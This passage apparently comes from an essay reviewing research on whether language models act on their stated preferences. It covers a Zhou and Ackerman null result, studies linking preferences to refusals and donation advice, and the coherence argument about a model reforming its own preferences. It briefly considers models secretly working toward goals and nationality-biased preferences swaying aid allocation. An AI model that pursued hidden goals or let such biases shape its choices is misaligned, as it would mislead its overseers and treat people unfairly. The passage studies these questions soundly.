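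Other experiments have found closer links between what models say and what they do. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' stated motivation for different tasks matched the tasks they chose. But a model may report more motivation for tasks it expects to do well, whereas Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only the reward. They also cite a study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

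If the null result holds for more capable models, it weakens the coherence argument's claim that a model would have reason to reform its own preferences. A model that doesn't work for the outcomes it ranks highly may not mind losing them either. Developers and customers would still want to stop it from wasting their money.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that undesirable preferences found through pairwise choices, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others, are not necessarily a safety concern. This is reasonable if the worry is that a model will secretly work towards them. But if someone asks a model to allocate aid between countries, these preferences could affect its choice even if it never works towards them. A money pump doesn't require such effort either, since the trader only needs the model to accept the next offer.
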